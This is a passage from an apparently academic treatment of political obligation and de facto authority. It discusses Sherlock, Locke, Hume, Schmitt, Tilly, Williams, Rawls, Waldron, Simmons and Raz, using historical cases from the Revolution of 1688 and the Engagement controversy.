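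The nonjurors also used the biblical story of Athaliah against Sherlock. Athaliah, the mother of a dead king of Judah, killed the royal family and reigned for six years. The infant Joash survived in hiding, and the priest Jehoiada then crowned him and had Athaliah put to death. If six years of undisturbed rule had given her God's authority, Jehoiada was a rebel, but the biblical account is plainly favorable to him. Sherlock answered that God had expressly promised the throne of Judah to David's descendants, so events could not transfer it to anyone else. This answer saves his theory but concedes that a ruler can have full control for years without God's authority. Anyone who thought God had established England's hereditary monarchy could then argue that events had not transferred James's throne either.

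### What counts as settled

Sherlock thought a government was settled when the new prince administered everything in his own name, the estates of the realm and most of the nation had submitted to him, and he could crush anyone who had not. He allowed for degrees of settlement, so people might owe a half-settled government some compliance but not full allegiance. This improved on Saunders, who had held that a power was lawful as soon as it had full possession. It also explains why Sherlock took the oath a month after William beat James at the Battle of the Boyne. By his theory the battle was relevant evidence, because it made William's government more settled. His enemies were amused by the timing and suggested that the battle, rather than Bishop Overall, had persuaded him.

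Settlement includes submission by most of the nation, so it depends partly on the people who are waiting to see whether it has happened. If every clergyman in 1689 had refused to swear until everyone else had sworn, the government would have stayed unsettled. Sherlock's degrees of compliance help, since people can pay taxes and keep the peace while they wait. But somebody has to give full allegiance first, and the theory provides no reason to be the first.

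Each subject also has to judge whether the government is settled. Sherlock thought that anyone could see who was governing England, and he was right about daily administration, but it was harder to see whether the government would last. James still had soldiers in Ireland until October 1691, and he had the support of a French king with a large army. A nonjuror who expected a landing in Kent could reasonably call William's government unsettled. A test based only on who governs today is easy to apply, but it gives authority to anyone who holds a capital for a month. Adding the requirement that the ruler will still be governing in five years would prevent ordinary people from applying the test with any confidence.

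The hardest case for Sherlock was the republic. His critics said that his theory would have required the English to give their allegiance to the Rump and then to Cromwell, which no Anglican clergyman could admit. *The Struggle for Sovereignty* reprints a pamphlet of 1691, attributed to Sherlock, that defends him against this charge. According to its full title, William and Mary's government is thoroughly settled, people can submit to it without Hobbes's principles, and nobody owed allegiance to the usurpers after the civil war. Its main argument is that the earlier regimes had kept changing and had never had the free submission of the nation's estates. This is partly right, since England had several constitutions between 1649 and 1660. But no army in England could have challenged Cromwell between his victory at Worcester in 1651 and his death in 1658. Judged by its ability to crush opponents,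 his government was at least as settled as William's. Sherlock could exclude it only by giving more weight to the nation's submission, which brought him closer to saying that authority comes from consent.

### Locke on conquest and usurpation

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* came out late in 1689, though he had written most of it some years earlier. In the preface he hopes to establish William's title "in the Consent of the People", and in chapters 16 and 17 he argues that neither conquest nor usurpation can replace consent. Peter Laslett, who edited the book, thought an argument about conquest would have been irrelevant in 1689. Goldie disagrees, and he seems to be right about how readers would have taken the argument, since bishops were then defending William as a conqueror.

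Locke first considers a conqueror who had no just cause for war. He compares him to a robber who breaks into a man's house and, with a dagger at his throat, makes him sign over his estate. Nobody thinks the robber then owns the estate, and Locke says that an unjust conqueror has no better title. The crime is equal "whether committed by the wearer of a Crown, or some petty Villain". Both victims keep their right, and the only difference is that the householder can go to court, while a conquered nation usually has no court to go to.

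Hobbes held that promises to a thief and to a conqueror both bind. Locke argues instead that a promise made under unjust force does not bind, because the person who used the force has no right to benefit from it. Like Hobbes, he treats the thief and the conqueror alike, and his view also fits most people's belief that the thief should give the money back. But Locke gives up the practical advantage of Hobbes's rule, which gave victors a reason to release their prisoners.

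Locke argues that even a conqueror with a just cause gains much less than royalists and engagers had supposed. The conqueror has power over the lives of those who took part in the unjust war against him, but not over their neighbours who did not, or over their children. He may take reparations, but not land that the losers' families need to live on. Locke says that war damage seldom exceeds the value of a few years' harvests, while farmland goes on producing for ever. So the next generation is free, and a government needs its consent to rule it.

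Locke did not think that the passage of time could supply that agreement. He thought that the Greek Christians could justly throw off Turkish rule whenever they had the power, although the Turks had held their country for more than two centuries. In chapter 17, he calls usurpation "a kind of domestic Conquest", in which someone takes an office that the constitution gives to another. The usurper has no right to obedience until the people are "both at liberty to consent, and have actually consented" to his keeping it.

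Locke would tell a subject of the Rump that he may comply, as a householder may hand a robber his purse, but owes the Rump nothing for having taken power. Locke does not require him to resist, and warns that anyone who takes up arms must be sure that he is in the right and that the right is worth the trouble. He therefore leaves a farmer in an occupied village as free to pay his taxes as Ascham did. The farmer must still respect his neighbour's property, because the law of nature already forbids theft. Locke says less about the rules Ascham could have relied on, such as which court hears a dispute over a will. People need these rules before they have had a chance to agree on a ruler.

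It is also hard to say when people are at liberty to consent. The voters who chose the Convention were a small part of the nation, and Dutch soldiers were guarding London while it met. A clergyman who would lose his house and income if he refused the oath might well have asked whether he was at liberty. Locke could reply that the Convention consented for the nation and that a majority binds the rest. But the Rump had also claimed to act for the nation, so the dispute would return to who could properly represent it.

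In chapter 8 Locke says that a man gives tacit consent to a government by owning land in its territory, lodging there for a week or even travelling freely on the highway. If this were enough under a usurper, a conquered people would consent just by using the roads, and chapters 16 and 17, on conquest and usurpation, would have no effect. Locke must mean that tacit consent counts only under a government that is already rightful. Tacit consent can then explain why a visitor must obey the law, but not how any government became rightful.

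### Hume's reason for obedience

David Hume thought that almost no government would pass Locke's test. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748) he wrote that nearly all the governments in existence or on record began in usurpation, conquest or both. Even in the Revolution of 1688, he argued, only the succession to the crown changed, and "the majority of seven hundred" decided that for nearly ten million people. As for tacit consent, he argued that a poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages has no real choice about staying in his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who does not freely consent to the captain's authority by failing to jump into the sea.

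Hume's more important argument would hold even if people had consented. If someone says that people must obey because they promised to, Hume asks why they must keep their promises. He answers that people could not trade or live together safely unless they generally kept their word. They could not do either without government, so the same reason supports obedience directly, and appealing to a promise adds no further support. People must obey, he writes, "because society could not otherwise subsist".

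In book 3 of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume explains why society needs government. Everybody gains in the long run if people respect one another's property, but a man who can take his neighbour's sheep tonight cares more about the sheep than about the distant harm to public order. People cannot change this preference, but they can give a few magistrates an immediate interest in enforcing the rules. People owe obedience because of "the security and protection" they enjoy under government. This is close to Hobbes's view of what obedience is for, but it does not require a promise, as Hobbes's did. A landlord who announces every year at the market cross that he does not accept the republic still owes it obedience, because his neighbours depend on public order whatever he says.

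An obvious objection is that society would survive if one landlord refused. Hume relies here on general rules. A rule that let each person disobey whenever his own disobedience did little harm would let nearly everyone disobey, and the combined harm would be great. This argument shows that people have good reason to want a general rule of obedience. It is less clear that the argument gives the landlord a duty to obey when breaking the rule would hurt nobody.

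### Choosing the ruler

Although society needs government, people must still decide which government to obey. Hume takes up this question in part 2, section 10, of the same book. If everyone obeyed whichever ruler he thought would serve the public best, people would disagree and fight, and lose the order that government exists to provide. They therefore need rules for identifying a ruler without judging his merits. Hume lists five, which people also use, with some changes, to decide who owns things. The table applies them to the two crises the pamphleteers had argued about.

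| Hume's rule | Whom it favoured in 1649 | Whom it favoured in 1689 |
|---|---|---|
| Long possession | The Stuart monarchy | The Stuart monarchy, with James at its head |
| Present possession | The Rump | William and Mary |
| Conquest | The Rump, through its army | William, if he counts as a conqueror |
| Succession | Charles II | James II |
| Positive law (what the legislature has laid down) | Charles II, unless the Rump's own acts counted | James under the old law, William and Mary under the Convention's |

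Hume gives long possession the most weight. Present possession comes second and applies where no government has held power for long. He recognizes the objection that this rewards usurpers. People do not let a thief keep a stolen farm just because he holds it, since that would encourage theft and keep owners from recovering their property. Hume admits that the same reasons seem to apply to a stolen crown. But a court can return a farm without bloodshed, whereas people can hardly change a government without a war. He therefore gives present possession more weight in politics than in private property.

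This answers Sanderson's objection to Ascham more directly than Ascham did. Hume accepts that obeying usurpers does harm by encouraging ambitious men, but thinks that refusing to obey them usually does more. Which harm is greater depends on the facts. A country that has a coup every three years has more reason to worry about encouraging the next one than a country that has had one in a century.

Hume's rules also differ from Sherlock's in making no claim about God's authority. They are conventions that help people settle on the same ruler, and their force comes from the peace that results. They can therefore conflict without anyone having misread God's will. When they conflict, as they did in both columns of the table, Hume thinks reason often cannot find a correct answer because there is none, and that people should give way to the interests of peace and liberty. A royalist and an engager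 in 1650 could each have cited two or three good rules. Hume's account may describe their situation accurately, but it would not have told a man asked to sign the Engagement whether he should.

Hume remarks that princes often seem to acquire a right from their successors as well as from their ancestors. People might fairly have called William a usurper in 1689, but by the 1740s other monarchs had followed him under the same settlement for decades, so long possession had begun to favour the Revolution. When James's grandson landed in Scotland in 1745 to claim the throne for his father, he was asking people to overturn an established government. Hume is far from Locke on this point. Locke held that two centuries of Turkish rule over the Greeks had created no right to their obedience, but on Hume's view it had created the strongest kind of title there is.

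Hume bases the duty to obey on the security that government provides, so the duty ends when a government, however long established, becomes so oppressive that people would be safer without it. He thinks nobody has ever blamed the Romans who rose against Nero. A Lockean may resist a mild usurper because the usurper has no right to rule, but Hume allows resistance only when a ruler does severe harm. In "Of Passive Obedience" (1748) he calls resistance "the last refuge in desperate cases", because rebellion kills people and rulers who fear it govern more harshly.

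Hume refused to say exactly how bad a government must be before people may resist it, and doubted that any law or philosopher could. He thought the threshold was lower in Britain than elsewhere, because the constitution divided power between king and Parliament, and Parliament's share would be worthless if its members could not defend it against a king who tried to take it. He could therefore defend the resistance to James II, who had threatened that division, without claiming that the people had chosen William.

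## Protection and domination in Schmitt, Tilly and Williams

Hume thought that people owe obedience because government gives them security. The German jurist Carl Schmitt based the state on the same link between protection and obedience but, unlike Hume, had no interest in when people may resist. He developed his view under the Weimar Republic, whose parliamentary government he thought weak. He joined the Nazi Party in May 1933 and went on to defend its policies in print.

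### Schmitt's first principle of the state

In *The Concept of the Political* (2007), an English translation of his 1932 edition, Schmitt argues that politics rests on the distinction between friends and enemies. He defines an enemy as a group that one's own group might have to fight to the death. In his view, a people exists politically only as long as it decides for itself who its enemies are.

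Schmitt thinks that if a people tires of defending itself and disarms, another people will defend it and, by doing so, rule it. "The protector then decides who the enemy is", he writes, so a small country that relies on its neighbour's army also lets the neighbour choose its wars. He sees the same exchange between lord and vassal, and between a protectorate and the stronger state that defends it. He concludes that no legitimate order can exist without protection and obedience. He calls this principle, *protego ergo obligo* (I protect, therefore I oblige), the *cogito ergo sum* of the state. Descartes had treated "I think, therefore I am" as a truth he could not doubt, and Schmitt wanted an equally firm starting point for political theory.

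Schmitt credits the principle to Hobbes, who wrote at the end of *Leviathan* that his purpose was to show people the mutual relation between protection and obedience. Schmitt thought Hobbes had learned this from the civil war, because war destroys the illusions about law and legitimacy that people hold in safer times. If parties inside a state can protect their members better than the state, he says, the state becomes an annex of the parties, and each citizen "knows whom he has to obey". German readers in 1932 had seen the Nazi and Communist parties' own uniformed men fighting in the streets.

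These examples support the claim that a country that cannot defend itself will probably have to do what its defender wants. That is a claim about power, and it does not show that the country would be wrong to refuse. Schmitt's principle is also hard to read as a claim about duty, because he says that no norm, ideal or law can justify people in killing one another, and that only a real threat to their way of life can. The obedience he has in mind includes killing and dying on command. If no norm can justify killing, it is unclear how protection could make such obedience a duty.

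The philosopher Leo Strauss raised a related difficulty in notes that the modern edition of Schmitt reprints. Schmitt's state can demand that its members be ready to die, whereas Hobbes requires only conditional obedience and excuses some timid men from fighting. Strauss calls Hobbes the founder of liberalism because, for Hobbes, the individual's right to life comes before the state and limits it. Schmitt has to explain how a person's safety can be a reason to give up his life. He could say that some must die so that the rest are safe. But the soldier would then owe his obedience to the people he saves, and Schmitt would need an argument about fairness that he does not give.

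Schmitt came to regard Hobbes's concern for the individual as a mistake. Stanton (2011), in *Hobbes and Schmitt*, explains that Schmitt objected both to the agreement among self-interested individuals and to the freedom of private conscience, which he thought had destroyed Hobbes's state from within. Schmitt's critics answer that he accepted only the parts of Hobbes he liked. Ulrich Steinvorth, one of these critics, says that the principle that gives the sovereign absolute power also gives everyone irrevocable rights. Bramhall had earlier criticized the same feature because it made the authority of each command depend on whether the subject judged it safe to obey.

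Stanton partly defends Schmitt. He argues that Hobbes did not think individuals had literally made the state by agreement. They become a people by thinking of themselves *as if* they had bound themselves to one sovereign, and they are free and equal because they are all equally subject to him. This is a plausible account of the covenant, but individuals must still judge when their obligation ends, since Hobbes's ploughman still has to see whose soldiers hold the town.

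Schmitt's argument also requires someone to judge whether protection has ceased. In 1938, as Stanton notes, he wrote that if protection ceases, "every obligation to obey ceases". Like Hobbes's sovereign, the protector is unlikely to admit that this has happened. The German government had taken citizenship away from Jews in 1935, and in November 1938 its own men attacked their homes and synagogues, but it still expected them to obey its laws. By Schmitt's principle, they had no obligation to obey it. But he also let the state decide who its enemies were, so it could keep claiming to protect the people while attacking some of them.

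### Tilly's protection racket

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the American sociologist Charles Tilly defines a racketeer as someone "who produces both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it". A legitimate protector supplies a shield that people need but has little control over whether the danger appears, and his claim to legitimacy is stronger if he charges no more than his competitors. The difference is one of degree, since a local gangster who extorts money from a brothel may also be its best protection against the police.

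Tilly argues that a government runs a protection racket to the extent that the threats it guards against are imaginary or result from its own activities. Governments often provoke or invent foreign threats, and their taxes and repression are often the greatest danger to their citizens' livelihoods.

Tilly supports the comparison with evidence from the history of western Europe, where he thinks rulers built states without meaning to. They fought to defeat their rivals, and to fund the fighting they needed tax collectors, lenders and officials. At first a king's violence looked much like anyone else's. Kings licensed pirates, hired bandits and expected their soldiers to live by plunder, and many soldiers kept plundering after they were dismissed. The difference became clear only as rulers disarmed their competitors. The Tudors broke up the private armies of the English lords and destroyed their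 fortresses. In France in the 1620s, Louis XIII and his minister Richelieu destroyed the castles of rebel lords, both Protestant and Catholic.

An earlier version, Tilly's *Warmaking and Statemaking as Organized Crime* (1982), traces the growth of French royal debt. In 1522 Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from Paris merchants at 12.5 per cent to fight the emperor Charles V. By 1595 the debt had reached 300 million francs. When Louis XIV died in 1715 it was about 3 billion, or some eighteen years of royal revenue. French taxpayers were paying for protection in wars their own kings had often started.

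Tilly uses the economic historian Frederic Lane's method of measuring the overcharge. Suppose a prince collects £75 million in taxes and spends £50 million of it on holding off enemies and keeping his subjects in line. The remaining £25 million is tribute. A merchant may still do well under this prince. If the merchant pays £10 for safe access to foreign markets and his foreign competitor pays another prince £15, the merchant has a £5 advantage. A ruler can therefore exploit people and benefit some of them at the same time.

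Tilly objects that Lane lumps together different uses of force, and separating them changes the size of the overcharge. If the prince spends £15 million on garrisons that force his subjects to pay, they are paying that £15 million for their own coercion. The protection then costs £35 million and the overcharge is £40 million.

By his own account, Tilly offers few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name". His history shows fairly clearly that kings overcharged for protection and used force to collect, but it is harder to show that each king produced the danger he guarded against. Charles V and Francis I together produced much of the danger their subjects faced, but neither could have removed it alone. French peasants needed protection from Charles's armies, and peasants in Charles's lands needed it from the French. If Francis had disbanded his army, the French peasants might have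 been worse off.

A government's violent beginning also does not determine what it later becomes. Tilly thinks that popular resistance forced European rulers to concede real protection and limits on their own power. The rulers came to depend on courts, assemblies and lenders who could refuse them. He does not say that this made their rule morally right. He follows the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe in defining "legitimacy" as the probability that other authorities will back a ruler's decisions. By that definition, a usurper becomes more legitimate each time a foreign king receives his ambassador, the practice Ascham had relied on.

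### Whether a victim owes the racketeer

Suppose a baker pays a gang £50 a week because it will burn down her shop if she refuses. She has a good reason to pay. But she does nothing wrong if she keeps quiet when the collector forgets to come one week, or if she lies to him about her takings. According to Tilly, Lane dismissed the objection that customers are forced to buy such protection, saying that they could always refuse and take the consequences. Anyone facing a robber can do that too, and it does not give the robber a right to the money.

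If the gang threatens to burn the whole terrace, she probably does have a duty to pay. But she owes that duty to the families next door, and it ends as soon as the police arrest the gang or the families move out. If she doesn't pay, the gang can't complain that she has wronged it.

A gang that really does protect the shopkeeper is a harder case. It spends £5 a week per shop keeping out a second gang that it doesn't control. If she asks for its help, she may owe it something in return. The other £45 she pays is still extortion. Even the £5 is doubtful if the gang would beat up any watchman she hired instead, because nobody can then tell whether she would have chosen to buy the gang's services.

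Even an honest protector does not automatically have a claim to obedience. A security firm with no connection to any criminal might patrol a shopkeeper's street cheaply and well, though she never hired it, and then send her a bill. The firm meets Tilly's description of a legitimate protector, but she does not seem to owe it the money, and she certainly need not obey its instructions about when to open her shop. Tilly's distinction can therefore rule out a protector's claim to obedience but cannot establish one.

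A state differs from a firm because a country can't easily have several armies competing for customers. This is a strong reason to have one government, as Hobbes and Hume both saw. But people can accept it and still ask why they should obey the particular government that has power over them.

### Williams's demand for a justification

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a state must be able to answer that question. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), a posthumous essay collection, he agrees with Hobbes that the first political question is how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. It is first because people cannot settle, or even raise, other political questions until they have some answer to it. They have to keep answering it, since order can break down again.

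For Williams, a state must solve this problem to be legitimate, but solving it is not always enough. A state that terrorises people has become part of the problem. The state must therefore be able to explain how its rule differs from the violence it is supposed to replace, and the explanation "cannot simply be an account of successful domination". He calls this requirement the Basic Legitimation Demand.

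Williams derives the demand for justification from what states claim. A gang can take the baker's money without telling her that resistance would be wrong, but a state forbids resistance, punishes it as a crime and calls on others to condemn it. The state thereby claims to be doing something other than fighting her, so it must explain the difference. It makes this claim about how it treats every subject, so it owes every subject a justification.

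His contrasting example is ancient Sparta, which held a people called the Helots in bondage. The Spartans openly treated them as enemies, and in at least one period Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them when they took office. When the Helots rose, Williams says, they were simply fighting back. Sparta claimed no authority over them, so it had none to justify. A state that counts people as subjects but leaves them almost unprotected from its officials or their neighbours does claim authority over them, yet it cannot explain to them why they should not revolt. Schmitt's state could treat people as enemies and still demand their obedience, but on Williams's account it would have to give up one or the other.

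Williams holds that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count in its favor if that same power produced the acceptance. A dictator who controls every school may raise a generation that believes in his right to rule, but their belief is no evidence that he has one. Williams admits that it is difficult to say when power has "produced" a belief. Every government influences what children learn, and it would be too strict to disregard everything they come to believe as a result.

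The principle is easier to apply to the Engagement. A landlord who signed in 1650 to recover his right to sue for rent was accepting the republic under its own pressure, so his signature did little to justify its rule. The republic's supporters needed to offer him another justification, such as Rous's warning about disorder or the appeal to God's providence. Williams could allow that providence was a real justification in 1650, because he thinks what makes sense as a justification depends on what people believe at the time. He thinks many past states were legitimate without being liberal, but that in modern conditions the old defences of hierarchy no longer convince, and only a liberal state can generally meet the demand.

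### Whether morality comes back in

Williams meant his account as an alternative to "political moralism", his name for theories that work out moral principles first and then apply them to politics. His critics say that he relies on such principles himself. According to the political theorist Sleat, critics argue that theories like his either set moral conditions on legitimacy, which makes them moralist, or only describe who wins. Voinea, in *A Realist Critique of Moralism in Politics*, discusses the narrower charge that owing each person a justification presupposes that all people have equal worth, but thinks it misreads Williams. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, defends him against several similar criticisms.

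Williams's own answer is that the demand, even if it is a moral principle, comes from the difference between ruling people and terrorising them, not from a morality prior to politics. This answers the charge about equal worth well. A king may think that peasants matter less than nobles, but if he tells the peasants that rebellion would be wrong, he has to give them a reason.

The answer works less well for a ruler who gives up the claim. Sparta did not ask the Helots to accept anything, so it did not fail to justify its authority over them. Williams still says that slavery like theirs "surely violates rights", and that explaining why would take a longer account. It is hard to see how that account could avoid moral claims about what people may do to one another. His critics therefore seem right that he needs some morality from outside politics. He needs it to explain why a ruler should not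 simply treat people as enemies, though not to explain what a ruler owes those he calls subjects.

### Prudent compliance and obligation

Williams remarks that reasons for stopping a war differ from the reasons given by a claim to authority. A Helot who puts down his spear to save his life has an excellent reason, but he may pick it up again when the Spartans leave. Someone with a duty to obey a court has a reason that does not depend on whether the bailiff is watching. The court's order also changes what she ought to do, since she had no reason to be there on Tuesday until the judge fixed the hearing for that day.

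The baker's duty to her neighbours falls between these cases. It is a moral duty to comply, but not a duty to obey the gang.

| | Prudent compliance | Duty to other people | Duty to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The baker pays the gang to save her shop | She pays to save the families next door | She pays a tax that a legitimate government has set |
| If she could secretly avoid paying | She does no wrong | She does wrong only if it endangers them | She still does wrong |
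| Who could complain | Nobody | The families | The government, on behalf of its citizens |
| What ends the reason | The gang can no longer hurt her | Refusing no longer endangers anyone | The government loses its authority or exceeds it |

The last column holds only if a legitimate government can create such a duty, which Williams does not prove. He says what a state must offer before it can claim authority, but a subject might accept that her government is legitimate and still doubt that she must obey every law it makes.

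Schmitt's remark that a citizen in a civil war "knows whom he has to obey" fits the first column best. If a militia takes over a street from the police, residents will learn within hours whom it is dangerous to disobey. They may also have a duty to keep its curfew if breaking it would bring gunfire on their neighbours. But suppose the militia orders them to inform on the old mayor, and one resident can safely pretend to know nothing. She has no prudential reason to comply, and her silence puts nobody in danger. The militia would have to show that it has authority over her, and keeping looters out of her street is not enough to show that.

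## The natural duty to support just institutions, compared with de facto theory

A militia that controls a street would have a better claim to obedience if it also ran the street justly. On one influential view, people have a duty to support just institutions because those institutions are just, whoever set them up. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) describes this as a duty "to support and to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us". He adds that people must help to create just institutions where there are none, at least if doing so does not burden them too much.

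Rawls calls the duty natural because people have it without promising, joining or accepting anything. It applies to institutions that are as just as people can reasonably expect in the circumstances, even if they are imperfect. This standard is still demanding, because his principles of justice, among other things, require equal basic liberties, including the right to vote, and allow inequalities of wealth only if they benefit the worst off.

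Rawls defends the duty by asking what rules people would choose if they did not know what position they would have in society. They would want just institutions to last. If the duty bound only those who had agreed to it, others could stay out, and the government would have to rely more on force. So they would choose a duty that binds everyone. Klosko, in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, calls Rawls's arguments sketchy and unsatisfactory. This one does seem incomplete, because it explains why people would want everyone to support just institutions but not which institutions each person must support.

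The duty resembles a de facto theory because it requires neither consent nor title. In 1650, a person could owe obedience to the Rump without having promised it anything, even while publicly denouncing it. Kant came even closer to the engagers when he argued that people must obey the existing authority whatever its origin, even if a revolution created it.

The main difference is that Rawls's duty applies only to just institutions. Rous told people that they could obey the Rump without deciding whether it had acted lawfully, whereas Rawls would have them ask whether its courts, taxes and laws were just. That is a better question, but a farmer would have found it much harder to answer than whose soldiers held the town.

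### Which just institutions?

The American philosopher A. John Simmons doubts that most people have a duty to obey any existing state. In *Political Obligation and Authority*, he points out that people usually think they owe obedience to their own country in particular, which the value of justice does not explain. If an American must support American courts because they are just, she must also support just Swedish courts. Philosophers call this the particularity problem. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) applies the point to taxes. A general duty to promote justice does not require a taxpayer to pay her own state rather than send the money to a needier just state elsewhere.

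Rawls tries to avoid it by limiting the duty to institutions that "apply to us". Simmons attacked that phrase in a 1979 book, using an example that *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (Waldron, 1993) quotes. In the example, some people in Montana set up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which circulates papers, creates jobs and pays unemployment benefits. It distributes all of these justly and funds them from philosophers' dues. The Institute then expands eastward, and Simmons gets a letter asking him to pay. He is a philosopher and may benefit from the Institute in future, but he thinks he owes it nothing, because people "cannot simply force institutions on me, no matter how just".

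The example makes it hard to say what "apply" means. If an institution applies to everyone its rules are meant to cover, the Institute applies to Simmons, and a rebel movement that appoints its own officials and passes laws for a whole country applies to everyone who lives there. But if an institution applies only to people who have joined it or accepted its benefits, then joining or accepting benefits seems to create the duty. Rawls's theory would then depend on consent or fairness, which he meant to avoid.

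A de facto theorist has no such difficulty. For Ascham, a subject obeys the party that possesses his livelihood, and usually only one party does. Waldron's defence of the natural duty uses actual power in a similar way, but gives it a smaller role.

### Waldron's insiders and outsiders

Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, begins by arguing that everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions, even in countries they have nothing to do with. His example is the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French agents bombed in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing an activist. By Waldron's account, French officials then hindered the New Zealand police, and France persuaded the British and American governments to press New Zealand to release the convicted agents. The officials in Paris had never agreed to obey New Zealand law and had probably received no benefit from it, so neither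 consent nor fairness explains why it was wrong for them to obstruct its courts.

A New Zealander owes her courts more than this, since she must also accept their decisions. Waldron explains the difference by arguing that some principles of justice cover only certain people. A father who divides a cake equally among his five children need not give a slice to the boy next door if the boy's own parents have already given him some. Such a limit can be arbitrary, so Waldron needs a reason to draw one around a territory. He takes his reason from Kant, who held that people who cannot avoid living side by side must settle their conflicts under a common law. People mostly have conflicts over land and goods with those who live near them, and they cannot wait for a worldwide settlement.

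Suppose that the farms in a valley all draw water from one river, and that justice gives each farm an equal share. A water court measures the flow and settles disputes. Each farmer must take no more than his share and accept the court's ruling when the farmers disagree about its size. They have these duties because the court exists to do justice between them. A tourist has no share to keep to and no dispute for the court to settle, but he must not jam the sluice gates. In Waldron's terms, the farmers are insiders and the tourist is an outsider, although the farmers never signed an agreement. New Zealand's laws apply to a New Zealander in the same sense, because they exist to settle what she and her neighbours owe one another.

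This leaves the question of who may act as the court. Waldron sets three tests:

- The body must be just.
- It must be able to do justice in the territory. Nobody owes obedience to a hopeless insurgency or a government in exile merely because it would rule well.
- There must be a good reason to recognise this body and not a rival.

Waldron calls the last test "legitimacy", by which he means that the body stands out as the one to support, a narrower idea than the moral standing to rule. Usually a state passes if it controls the territory without a serious challenger. If two bodies compete, people may have reason to prefer the more powerful one or the one with more popular support. Consent here serves to pick out the body to support rather than to promise obedience to it. If most of the valley backs one water court, a farmer who preferred another must still accept the chosen court's rulings,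 and outsiders must not interfere with it.

Waldron can now answer the example of the Institute. The Institute divides its benefits fairly, but justice does not require philosophers to pay for extra help to other philosophers. He then imagines an institute that gives homeless people what justice entitles them to. He thinks people might have to send this institute the amount it asked for if it were effective and nobody else was doing the job. He admits that this conclusion is uncomfortable, but suspects that some of the discomfort comes from people's bad faith about justice.

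Waldron uses power both to rule out bodies that cannot do the job and to choose among those that can. The engager Rous reasoned similarly when he asked people to support the government they had because no other was available. But Waldron uses power to choose only among bodies that are already just.

### Simmons on the unwilling

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons answers arguments similar to Waldron's, though he does not discuss Waldron's article. He separates whether a state is a good thing to have from whether it has a right to rule a particular person. A business can be honest, useful and generous to its customers without having a right to make anyone a customer. Simmons agrees that states do far more important things than businesses, but thinks neither may force unwilling people to take part. A state gets a right to someone's obedience from what has happened between them, such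 as her giving consent.

Simmons applies a similar distinction to a state that only protects people, which the philosopher Robert Nozick thought was the only justifiable kind. On Simmons's reading of Nozick's theory, if such a state had imposed itself by force, it would have no more right to enforce justice than a group of its subjects would. Even if it protected everyone in the country, it would have a monopoly of force in fact but no right to one.

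Simmons also argues that living in a just state's territory does not by itself create a special tie to it. People in dangerous inner-city districts, or in remote areas that the state largely ignores, may get almost nothing from it, and he thinks they owe it no more than foreigners do. This is a good objection to Waldron, who bases residents' special duty on the state's task of doing justice to their claims. Waldron could reply that the state fails his test of effectiveness in those places. But the state would then lack authority in parts of its own territory, such as a housing estate ten miles from the capital.

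Simmons's broadest argument is that a state can do its work without everyone's participation. A person who refuses to join can still respect other people's rights and give money to the poor. She can also fight for justice abroad, as some American pilots did when they went to China and England to resist Japan and Germany. At worst, he says, her refusal is eccentric or "unneighborly".

This is plausible for a farmer who stops using the river and collects rain, but less so for one who keeps drawing river water and ignores the court. The second farmer cannot respect his neighbours' shares unless there is some way to settle what they are, and if he relies on his own measurements, he makes himself the judge of everyone's share. Simmons allows that a person must obey if accepting membership is the only way to fulfil some other duty. He and Waldron may therefore disagree less about the river case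 than they seem to.

They disagree more about whether the farmers must also pay for a festival that the court decides to hold. Simmons objects that arguments from the necessity of government cannot explain why people must obey when the government can do its necessary work without their obedience. Rous's ship example has the same limit. Greenawalt (1985), in *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law*, accepts a natural duty to obey but argues that it does not cover every application of just laws, even under just regimes. That seems right, because the natural duty is most convincing where people need a common rule to treat one another justly, and less so as the state's commands move away from that need.

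Another objection concerns borders. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* suggest, on Simmons's behalf, that Waldron's reply is circular, because states made the limited principles that they then claim a right to administer. Waldron can answer that the limits come from where people live. This works well for the valley but less well for actual countries, where a farmer beside a border may have more conflicts with the farmer across the road, who lives in another state, than with anyone in his own capital.

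In a later book, *Boundaries of Authority*, Simmons argues that a state must explain why it has a right to rule these particular people and this particular space. Suppose a well-run republic seizes a border district from an equally well-run neighbour and treats the inhabitants exactly like its other citizens. Waldron can condemn the invasion, since it undermined a just institution. But once the neighbour has given up, the invader seems to pass all three of his tests, so the inhabitants would have to obey it. Here his theory comes closest to de facto theory. This seems tolerable for everyday law, because the inhabitants need courts and only one state now supplies them. Under Waldron's tests, they may still campaign peacefully to rejoin their old country.

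Simmons would say that the invader has no right to rule them, but he also concludes that no existing state is legitimate even with respect to most of its subjects. He still thinks that decent states deserve support, and that people should decide case by case how to respond to their laws.

### Raz on rulers who serve

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority exists to serve the people subject to it. On his account, a ruler has authority over people if they are likely to comply better with the reasons they already have by following the ruler's directives than by deciding for themselves what to do. The directives should be based on those reasons. Once issued, they replace those reasons in people's deliberation, because people who reopened the question every time would lose the benefit of the ruler's judgement.

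Suppose a colonel has seized a town after a siege. His surgeons have found that every well but the north one is foul, so he orders people to use only that well. They already have good reason to avoid cholera, and most of them cannot test the water. They will do better if they follow the order, so he has authority over them on this matter, although he has no title to the town. If he also orders them to attend his church, his soldiers make it dangerous to disobey, but the order does not help them do anything they already had reason to do.

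Raz thought that political authority generally needs effective power, because governments serve people largely by getting them to act together. A doctor can have authority about a fever without soldiers, since her knowledge is enough. But if the north well is small, people also need a timetable, and a timetable helps only if most people keep to it. The exiled mayor might write an equally good one in the next county, but nobody in the town would follow it. Raz did not think power was enough, however. He distinguished bare power from de facto authority, whose holder claims a right to rule and gets many people to accept the claim, and he held that even de facto authority need not be legitimate.

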